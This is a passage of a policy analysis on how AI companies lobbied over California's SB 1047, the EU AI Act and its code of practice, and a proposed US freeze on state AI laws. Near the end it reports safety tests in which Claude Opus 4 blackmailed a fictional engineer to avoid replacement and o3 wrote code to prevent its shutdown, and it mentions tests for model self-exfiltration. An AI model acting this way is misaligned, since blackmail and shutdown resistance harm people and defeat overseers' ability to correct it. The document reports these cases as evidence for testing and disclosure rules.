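In June, Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, told Assembly members and the Newsom administration that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Markup reported that Google also told lawmakers California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI.

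Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, wrote to Wiener the same month. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as objecting that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing that the bill required. This is compatible with OpenAI's promise to test its models, because each company can choose its own tests. But without agreement on which tests were good enough, it would have been hard to judge whether a company had complied.

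Meta had a further reason to worry because its Llama models are open-weight, meaning that it publishes their weights and anyone can download, run and modify them. The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users or withdraw the copies, and users can train away its safeguards. Meta argued that developers would release fewer models openly if they might have to answer for what other people did with them.

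Start-ups came into the argument mainly because many build products on open-weight models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that they do so because they can't afford to train their own. If Meta stopped publishing Llama, those companies would have to pay for a closed model or use an older open one. Wiener could say that the bill did not cover start-ups, since very few of them would train a model costing over $100 million. His answer was correct about coverage but did not address this indirect effect.

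Some of those who raised it did not want to defeat the bill. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that work on open-source software or AI, told Wiener on 8 August that they supported the goal of responsible development and that the bill had "significant room to be improved".

Russell and colleagues accepted that the bill might discourage some open releases, and thought it should. Nobody can take back a dangerous model after its weights are public, so they wanted developers to hesitate. They added that liability could change a release decision only if the developer itself believed the risk of catastrophe was too high. That claim goes too far, because a developer may also fear legal fees or a mistaken verdict. Those fears would discourage open releases more than paid ones, since a developer earns nothing directly from a model it gives away.

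### Andreessen Horowitz's objections

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investor in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers, sent a much more detailed letter than OpenAI did. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener on 2 August about the July version of the bill. He was replying to a public letter in which Wiener had accused the firm of making inaccurate claims.

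Several of Ramaswamy's objections were specific enough for Wiener to act on: the perjury penalty, the power to order a model's deletion, the vagueness of "reasonable assurance", and the lack of a cost threshold for fine-tuned models. The August amendments changed all four, though Ramaswamy's letter, like Anthropic's, may not have been the cause.

His argument that the bill would cover start-ups is less convincing. He wrote that early-stage start-ups' training costs routinely exceeded $100 million, but his evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. A company can raise $100 million without spending it all on computing power for one model. He also warned that at least three models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to the computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, but his examples, such as Google's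 Gemini 1.0 Ultra, exceeded it in their original training. He had better grounds for expecting the bill to cover more companies over time, because the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. The $100 million condition would have slowed this but not necessarily prevented it.

Ramaswamy read the July text as requiring developers to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled, which would make open release impossible. Wiener said the requirement covered only models in the developer's control. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes the final bill the same way. Ramaswamy also feared that attackers could exploit a built-in shutdown switch, a risk that neither Kwon nor Wiener discussed.

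Ramaswamy also disputed Wiener's answer about developers leaving California. The July text had no provision limiting the bill to developers that did business in the state. Courts generally presume that a state's laws do not apply outside its borders, so Ramaswamy thought developers could avoid the bill by moving out. He also argued that the burden on interstate commerce could make the law unconstitutional. Because of the veto, no court ruled on either question.

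His broadest complaint was that the bill regulated the development of a technology, while American law usually regulates products once they reach consumers. He pointed out that building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, and argued that the state should punish the people who commit them. That approach is reasonable for most software, but it is less reassuring for an attack that kills thousands of people, because punishing the attacker afterwards does little for the victims and a safeguard in the model might have prevented the attack.

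### Musk's endorsement

On 26 August, Musk wrote on X, his social network, that California should "probably" pass the bill, though he called it a "tough call" that would upset some people. His reason, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill*, was that he had supported regulating AI for over 20 years, just as governments regulate any other technology that could endanger the public.

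Musk's argument for regulating AI would support almost any safety bill. He did not mention any provision of SB 1047 or say what made the decision difficult. A legislator could learn from his post that the head of a frontier developer found the bill tolerable, but not what compliance would cost or which clause to change.

The post has some value as evidence because Musk seemed to be speaking against his own interest. Hetzner thought the bill would probably affect xAI, which had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis. Musk was also not known for welcoming Californian rules. He had moved Tesla's headquarters from California to Texas, which Ramaswamy had cited as proof of California's reputation for hostility to business. However, the bill would have placed the same duties on OpenAI, a competitor that Musk had co-founded and was suing, so his motives may have been mixed. He also risked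 little by posting.

Musk and Amodei, both chief executives, spoke in their own names and leaned towards the bill. The opponents' letters came from a strategy chief, a head of policy, a deputy privacy officer and an investor's lawyer. Their rank doesn't weaken their arguments, and Ramaswamy's letter contains far more legal argument than Musk's post. But legislators could not tell from these letters whether Altman or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg would personally defend their companies' opposition.

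### How both sides used the statements

In August the bill's opponents began to cite one another in their letters. Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, warned about withheld models in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, citing Meta's decision not to release one in Europe (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Two weeks later Kwon quoted her warning in support of OpenAI's position and added that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill. The next day the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and her colleague Ro Khanna when it requested a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, referred Newsom to another letter from members of Congress. After the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress, another industry group, published *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*.

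A legislator who counted the objections from companies and from members of Congress as independent judgements would overestimate the evidence against the bill. Lofgren's warning relied partly on how one company had behaved in a different market, and the companies and their associations then cited her in support of their own case. Members of Congress also had their own reasons to object, including their committees' claim to jurisdiction over AI.

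Supporters similarly cited Anthropic. Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted Amodei's view that the bill "presents a feasible compliance burden" to show that OpenAI's fears were exaggerated, although they disliked some of the changes Anthropic had obtained. Wiener named Anthropic among those who had helped refine the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta declared their support on 9 September. Their statement showed that people inside these companies disagreed about the bill, though 120 is a small share of the companies' current and former staff.

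Press coverage simplified the companies' positions. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) both repeated Wiener's remark about the "single provision" without mentioning that Kwon had objected to the enforcement bodies. Silicon Republic also listed Anthropic as an opponent, a day after Amodei's cautiously favourable letter.

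The legislature passed the bill despite the campaign against it. The Assembly vote was 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate approved an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May and the final one by 29 to 9, his office announced in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments had weakened parts of the bill.

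### Newsom's veto message

Newsom (2024) gave his reasons for the veto in a message to the Senate. He didn't name any companies, so readers can only compare his arguments with those of the companies that opposed the bill.

| Opponents' argument | Who made it | Newsom's message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security risks belong to federal agencies | OpenAI | Rejected |
| State enforcement would split scarce expertise | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
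| Companies or engineers would leave California | OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz | Not mentioned |
| The bill would hold back innovation | All four companies | Repeated |
| The state should regulate uses instead of development | Andreessen Horowitz | Repeated in a similar form |
| The thresholds are arbitrary | Andreessen Horowitz | Criticised for a different reason |
| Nobody has agreed on how to test for these risks | Meta | Partly repeated, as a call for rules based on evidence |
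| Open-weight models and start-ups would suffer | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz | Not mentioned |

Newsom said "I disagree" to people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and added that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act. This is close to Wiener's answer to OpenAI. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work approvingly as a source of evidence for policymakers, not as a reason for the state to stay out.

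Newsom's main objection was that SB 1047 selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". Ramaswamy had attacked the thresholds because he feared they would catch too many companies, whereas Newsom thought they would miss some of the danger. A legislature that acted on Newsom's objection might extend the duties to smaller models, which Andreessen Horowitz particularly wanted to avoid.

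Newsom instead wanted the law to consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model. His approach makes sense for a program that screens job applicants or controls a power grid, but it works less well for deliberate misuse. Russell and colleagues had asked what the "application" would be when a criminal uses a general-purpose model to cause mass harm, and Newsom's message contains no answer. Size is admittedly a crude guide to a model's danger, but before any test results exist, the state needs some way to decide who must test.

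### Whether the companies influenced the veto

The opponents got the outcome they wanted, but the veto message is poor evidence that their letters caused it. Newsom was worried about overregulation before most of the letters arrived. At a symposium in May, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it regulated too much, according to The Markup. The letters from Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI all came later, so they may have strengthened his view or given him better arguments for it, but they can't have created it. The companies could have talked to him or his staff before May, though.

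Similar wording doesn't help much either. Newsom called the bill "well-intentioned", as did Pelosi in August and CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, in a coalition's request for a veto. The phrase is so common in politics that all three could easily have chosen it independently.

The coalition's letter resembles the veto message more closely than OpenAI's letter does. The coalition objected to "regulating the technology itself" and offered to support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps based on the AI Safety Institute's standards. Newsom praised the institute's work, promised to keep working with the legislature, and announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted outside experts, who became the state's working group on frontier models. But this was also an obvious course for a governor who wanted some regulation and disliked this bill.

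The arguments missing from the message may also have influenced the veto. A veto message is a public justification, and a governor who feared that companies would leave might prefer not to say so, because he would seem to be giving in to a threat. The governor opened his case by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that he cared about keeping them.

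Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI had asked, but his message suggests he was unwilling to publicly adopt the company's central claim that the federal government should handle these risks. Learning more about why he vetoed the bill would require records of his meetings or earlier drafts of the message.

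## Europe's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024, three months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Because the Act took effect, legislators can compare what companies said about it with what the companies did afterwards. In 2025, most of the large developers signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, but xAI signed only one of the code's three chapters and Meta refused to sign.

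### What the Act and the code require

Two sets of rules in the Act matter here. One covers "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as choosing between job applicants. The other covers general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, whatever people use them for. The two sets take effect on different dates, but people who talk about "delaying the AI Act" often don't distinguish between them.

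Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Article 55 adds requirements for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. Their developers must also assess and reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the EU can also designate models below its computing threshold as having systemic risk, and that its rules cover societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, as well as the catastrophes that the American bills address.

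According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code's Transparency and Copyright chapters help all developers comply with Article 53, while its Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies subject to Article 55. Thirteen independent experts drew up the code. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

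Developers that sign the code can demonstrate compliance by following it, while others have to demonstrate compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a company likes the code, since a company that disliked it would still sign if it expected not signing to be worse.

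### Altman's warning in May 2023

On 24 May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Sam Altman said in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it was unable to comply with the AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that he promised to try to comply first but saw "technical limits to what's possible". His main objection was that the draft might class large models such as GPT-4 as high-risk systems. He called the law "not inherently flawed" and said the details mattered.

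Legislators could have met this objection by changing one definition, so it was more useful to them than OpenAI's later letter on SB 1047. But Altman did not say which high-risk requirement was technically impossible, so nobody could check the claim. The draft would also have made companies disclose the copyrighted material they trained on, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may leave the EU if regulations bite* (2023). A developer might want to avoid disclosing it for legal reasons as much as technical ones.

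Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, answered that legislators would not be "blackmailed by American companies" (The Decoder, *AI overregulation*, 2023). On 26 May, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). This didn't strictly contradict his earlier threat to leave, which was conditional, but it made the condition seem unlikely to be met. The Decoder thought that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google, which is plausible for a company that sells subscriptions.

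### The executives' letters of 2023 and 2025

A month later, more than 150 executives asked the EU to revise the draft, as Shin (2023) reported in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*. The chief executives of Siemens, Renault, Danone and Carrefour signed the open letter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Most signatories ran companies that would buy or adapt AI models. The exceptions included the three founders of Mistral, a French developer, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

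The executives objected that the Parliament's version regulated foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models, regardless of their use. They predicted "disproportionate compliance costs", liability risks, and that companies and investors would leave Europe, but gave no figures. They wanted the law to state only broad principles, with an EU-level body of experts working out the rest in dialogue with business and updating it as the technology changed. They also wanted a binding framework with the United States.

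The letter listed a duty of care in developing models, safety testing before release and standard labels for AI-generated content as requirements "that must be enforced". The first two were close to the core of SB 1047, which Meta opposed a year later partly because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for testing. LeCun's signature shows how easily an executive can accept a duty before anyone has drafted the legal text, though it doesn't prove that Meta ever took the letter's position.

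The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the investment firm General Catalyst, organised the second letter, which appeared on 3 July 2025. Euronews (2025) counted chief executives from more than 40 companies. The initiative's copy has 58 signatories, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz and a few trade association leaders. Twenty had also signed in 2023, among them Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive.

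This time they asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk duties due in August 2026 and the general-purpose duties due in August 2025. They complained that regulation was unclear and overlapping, and that the Commission had still not released the code of practice, which was a reasonable complaint from a developer with a month left to prepare. The letter again contained no estimate of what compliance would cost or what a delay would save. The signatories said they had detailed proposals but did not name any article for the Commission to amend.

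Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports that the Commission ruled out a general grace period "at this stage", and The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reports that it kept to the timetable. The Commission published the code on 10 July.

### Who signed the code

Mistral was the first leading developer to commit to the code and OpenAI the second, on 11 July, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Mensch had asked for a pause about a week earlier. Mistral's quick signature suggests that it could accept the duties it had wanted to suspend, although a company can want a rule postponed and, without contradicting itself, choose the easiest way to comply when the Commission refuses. Black Forest Labs, a German developer whose co-founder Robin Rombach signed the July letter,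 also joined the code.

OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that it would sign the code if the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the existing version. This condition protected the company against late changes. Anthropic and Google announced their decisions in separate posts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign but needed to read the documents first (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation* reprints the interview). Microsoft later signed.

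Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 early signatories on 1 August. The European Commission's list of September 2026 has 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list mentions xAI separately because the company signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

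Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign the code. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025), the Commission had already said that companies could opt out of individual chapters, so Meta could have signed only part of the code, as xAI did. Bertuzzi reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal is evidence against that accusation, although the prospect of lighter treatment did put pressure on the other companies.

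### Reasons for signing and refusing

The companies disagreed least about the Safety and Security chapter. Anthropic said that the frameworks the chapter requires build on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI pointed to its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023. xAI attacked the rest of the code but said, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, that it "supports AI safety". xAI (2026) credits the chapter for some of the terms in the company's June 2026 safety framework.

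The companies disagreed more about transparency. Anthropic saw public documentation of risks as the main reason to support the code, and wanted companies held accountable for it. Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* about requirements that could expose trade secrets and steps that could slow approvals. xAI called the parts of the Act and code that don't concern safety "profoundly detrimental to innovation". Neither Google nor xAI identified a particular disclosure that would cause harm, so a legislator cannot tell whether better protection for confidential information would have satisfied them.

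Google feared that the copyright provisions would depart from existing EU law, and xAI called them an over-reach. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention copyright in their announcements. Copyright has little to do with catastrophic risk, so a frontier safety bill could avoid this objection by leaving it to a separate law. The European code at least let a company reject one chapter and accept another.

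Kroet (2025) reports in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that Kaplan said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not single out any chapter. The code's drafters had anticipated the charge that it went beyond the Act. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes them as saying that the code helps companies meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

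That statement doesn't settle the matter, and Meta had a case on at least one provision. Under the Act's definition of a serious incident, developers might not have to report a security breach that caused no physical damage, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission's guidelines interpret the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the Safety and Security chapter has similar wording. A lawyer could reasonably call this an extension of the Act, though it seems a sensible one, since regulators would want to know about a stolen model before somebody used it. Kaplan would have helped legislators more by naming the provisions he had in mind.

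He cited the European executives' letter to support his position (LatestLY's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice* quotes the passage). But the executives wrote it a week before the Commission published the code, and complained, among other things, that they had not seen it. Their letter is evidence that many companies wanted more time, but it doesn't establish what they thought of the measures Meta objected to.

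None of these companies published an estimate of what following the code would cost. The figures in their announcements are about the benefits of AI. Google suggested AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to Europe's economy by 2034, and Anthropic cited a similar estimate. CCIA's European office called the code a "disproportionate burden" on developers, according to Axios' *EU lays out the rules for complying with its AI regime* (2025), but judging that requires some idea of both the size of the burden and the code's benefits.

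### What the companies obtained

The executives got part of their delay a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties were due. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Duties that moved from August 2026 to the earlier date were delayed by sixteen months.

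The rules on general-purpose models stayed on schedule. They had applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026 for new models and, according to Hill, from August 2027 for models already on the market. This delay in enforcement was already in the timetable when the Commission published the code, so it was not a concession made in the Omnibus.

| Demand | Who made it | Result |
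| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Altman, 2023 | Adopted: the Act gives them separate duties |
| State only broad principles for these models | Executives, 2023 | Refused: the duties are binding, though a voluntary code supplies much of the detail |
| Give the details to an expert EU body, in dialogue with business | Executives, 2023 | Partly adopted: the Commission has an AI Office, and outside experts wrote the code with companies taking part |
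| Agree a binding framework with the United States | Executives, 2023 | Not adopted |
| Pause the high-risk duties for two years | Executives, 2025 | Partly adopted in the Omnibus |
| Pause the general-purpose duties for two years | Executives, 2025 | Refused |

The delay therefore helped companies that use AI for sensitive purposes, such as banks and manufacturers, much more than it helped frontier developers in their role as developers. This is consistent with the list of signatories, few of whom trained large models.

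### Influence and coincidence

As with SB 1047, these matches between demands and results don't prove influence. On the high-risk label, Altman told Reuters in the same week as his warning that he had heard the draft was "going to get pulled back". If so, legislators were already considering the change, and his threat to leave can't have started it. OpenAI's earlier lobbying might have started it, since Perrigo notes that the company had argued its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk.

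There is better evidence that companies influenced the code. Google wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the first had, and thanked the Commission for the chance to comment. The text therefore moved in a direction Google liked while Google was taking part in the process, but this doesn't show which changes Google caused. Critics of the industry were lobbying too. ALLAI's *AI Experts urge Von der Leyen to Resist Attacks* describes an open letter that asked the Commission's president to withstand last-minute pressure against the code.

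The order of events suggests that the executives' letter was at most one of several influences on the Omnibus. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic asked for one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) adds that the Commission had said in June, a month before the executives wrote, that it was open to pausing the law if the tools for compliance were late. The executives also borrowed their slogan. The EU had already used a "stop the clock" law to postpone its sustainability rules, and Polish officials had suggested the same for AI, as Out-Law (2025) explains.

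The Commission also had a practical reason to delay the high-risk duties. Most of the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to meet them were behind schedule, according to *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter published by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. The general-purpose rules had their code by July 2025, which may explain why the Omnibus postponed only the high-risk duties. Lobbying is a less obvious explanation, because the same letter asked for both to be postponed.

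An unsigned lobbying paper from the Omnibus negotiations, *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, shows how hard it is to trace the influence of lobbying. It asked the EU to pause the general-purpose rules as well, until at least August 2028, and the EU did not. Its other two requests largely endorsed wording that the European Parliament had already proposed: an instruction to regulators to consider innovation, and an exception for companies with effective safeguards in a ban on AI-made sexual images of real people. Even if that wording had survived, it would have been unclear whether the lobbyists or the Parliament had secured it. To find out, a researcher would need papers sent before the Parliament wrote its text, such as the detailed proposals that the executives mentioned in 2025.

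## Federal rules, state laws and the proposed ten-year freeze

In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable AI models. Two years later he told a Senate committee that a heavy-handed approval process would be "disastrous" and that separate rules in every state would be "quite bad". House Republicans soon proposed to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei publicly opposed this freeze, although he and Altman both favoured a single federal standard. They differed mainly on what the standard should require and whether states should be free to regulate before it existed.

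### The licence Altman proposed in 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. In his opening statement, which Hendrix (2023) reproduces in *Transcript*, he called government intervention critical as models became more powerful. He suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

Altman was more specific when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do. He said he would form an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He would also require independent audits and create safety standards, including tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's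 computers. PBS (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global.

This plan went further than SB 1047 did a year later, since that bill would not have required developers to get the state's permission. Licensing protects the public better if the agency's tests are good, but it also increases the risk of regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the regulated companies), because an established developer can afford a long application and may help write the tests.

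Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed at the same hearing, saying that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Fortune (2023) reported that day that Altman and other industry leaders had also cautioned against heavy-handed rules, and IAPP reported that he thought any regulation had to leave room for innovation.

### What he told senators in 2025

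Altman returned on 8 May 2025 to testify before the Senate Commerce Committee, whose official record of the hearing is *Winning the AI Race* (2025). The chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by praising the light regulation of the early internet. He asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to copy the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process", and Altman answered that it would be disastrous.

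Most of his explanation was about limits on training data, obstacles to building data centres and making chips, and rules that might stop American companies from offering the products people wanted. He did not explain what would go wrong if an agency tested a handful of the most powerful models before release. He came closer when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He replied that European users wait months for some new models and features because of a long process before release. That delay is a real drawback, though how serious it is depends on how long the process takes and how many products it covers.

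Cruz had also given an inaccurate example, saying that SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated" and comparing it to a vehicle registration office for AI models. Both houses of the California legislature passed the bill by large majorities before Newsom vetoed it, and it would not have required the state to approve models. None of the four witnesses corrected him.

Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Altman to describe a country with a patchwork of state rules. He said he found it hard to imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets, and that he wanted one light-touch federal framework. At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one federal approach sounded great. He endorsed preemption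 in general, but his answer is weak evidence that he supported the ten-year freeze, whose text House Republicans had not yet released.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before release | A licensing agency for the most capable models | A heavy-handed process would be disastrous |
| Safety standards | Government sets tests that a model must pass | Industry works out standards first, and government may then adopt them |
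| Outside assessment | Independent audits required by law | External testing is important (in answer to a question about voluntary evaluations) |
| Level of government | A national or global agency | One federal framework instead of 50 sets of state rules |

### Whether Altman changed his mind

Part of the difference comes from the questions. Kennedy invited the witnesses to design a system of rules, while Cruz asked how much damage a bad one would do. A person could consistently favour licensing a few dangerous models and oppose a heavy-handed process for everything else.

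Altman did not draw that distinction, although it would have been the obvious way to defend his earlier proposal. A licence that depends on passing tests before release is a form of prior approval. He told Cruz that he was nervous about standards being set too early. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set AI standards, he was the only witness who did not say yes. He thought they could be helpful but were not necessary.

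Senator Brian Schatz asked Altman whether self-regulation was sufficient. Altman said it was not and that some policy was good, but added that, having learned more about how the world works, he was "more afraid that it could go too far". He didn't say what he had learned, so senators could not check whether it was a good reason to abandon licensing.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for Altman and some other industry leaders. The blog post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* offered a less flattering guess at the reason, that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The audience had changed, and Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. OpenAI had changed too. Altman told the committee that more than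 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, and a company that frequently releases products on that scale loses more from each month of delay.

In written answers after the hearing, he still supported OpenAI's voluntary partnership with the US AI Safety Institute, which he described as a good model for protecting national security, and wanted NIST to improve the science of testing. When Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden, the company replied only that it continued to prioritise safe, secure and transparent development. It was clearer about the commitments made in Seoul in 2024, saying it remained committed to fulfilling them.

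Altman most likely changed his view of licensing but still believed that government should have some role. It is harder to say whether he changed his view of state laws, because his 2023 proposal was about national and international rules. OpenAI had already argued for federal control in its letter against SB 1047.

### The freeze in Congress

Three days after the hearing, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released the text of the freeze as part of a tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The version that the House passed barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because it barred enforcement, the freeze would have suspended existing laws as well as blocking new ones.

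The text exempted state laws that made it easier to deploy AI, laws that treated AI the same way as comparable technology, and laws backed by criminal penalties. A general fraud statute would therefore have survived, but a disclosure law like SB 53, which applies only to AI developers and carries civil fines, almost certainly would not have. The bill created no federal safety duties to replace the state laws it would have suspended.

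The House passed the whole bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. The vote is weak evidence that members supported the freeze, because they were mainly voting on taxes, spending and healthcare. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene later said she had not known about the AI provision and would have voted against the bill if she had.

Republicans had put the freeze in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that other legislation usually needs. Every provision in such a bill has to be about the budget, so Cruz rewrote the freeze as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of certain broadband funds would have to refrain from enforcing AI laws. A state could have kept its laws by giving up the money, but that would have been harder for a poor rural state than for California.

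Officials from both parties opposed the freeze. Forty state attorneys general wrote against the House version in May, and 17 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision in June. Many of them worried about children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year freeze with Cruz. Their compromise exempted laws on those subjects unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. She withdrew her support within a day or so.

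The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the freeze. The margin overstates opposition to preemption, since Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. But it does show that almost no senator was willing to defend this version in public.

### Amodei's objection

Amodei had attacked the freeze on 5 June in a New York Times article, while the Senate was still working on it. He began with a test of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Testers let the model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement.

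He then gave examples from competitors. In tests by an outside research group, OpenAI's o3 model had written code to prevent its own shutdown, and Google had said that one of its Gemini models was close to being able to help people carry out cyberattacks. Amodei argued that developers were finding dangerous behaviour in their models and that the public needed to hear about it. He also described large benefits, including faster drug development, and did not call for the country to stop building AI.

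Anthropic designed the blackmail scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, and the engineer and the affair were fictional. Claude Opus 4 still chose blackmail in most runs. The tests are good evidence that models can behave in ways their developers did not intend. They support requiring developers to test models and disclose the results better than they support leaving regulation to the states, because a federal law could impose the same requirement.

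Amodei sympathised with the aim of avoiding inconsistent state laws and with fears about competition from China, but called a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so nobody could know what rules the country would need in ten. He argued that if Congress blocked the states without acting itself, the country would have neither state laws nor a national policy.

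State laws put pressure on companies to negotiate with Congress, and an unconditional freeze would have removed that pressure without securing federal rules in return. Congress could still have repealed the freeze or passed federal safety rules at any time, but either step would usually have needed the votes of 60 senators, and companies that benefited from the freeze would have had less reason to support a federal replacement.

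Amodei wanted the federal standard to be a disclosure law. Frontier developers would have to adopt policies for testing their models and publish on their websites how they intended to find and limit national security and other catastrophic risks. They would also have to say what they had done, based on the test results, to make a model safe before releasing it. Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published much of this, but worried that companies' incentives to do so might weaken as models became more powerful. In July, Anthropic followed the article with a more detailed framework that suggested exempting small developers, such as those with less than about $100 million in annual revenue.

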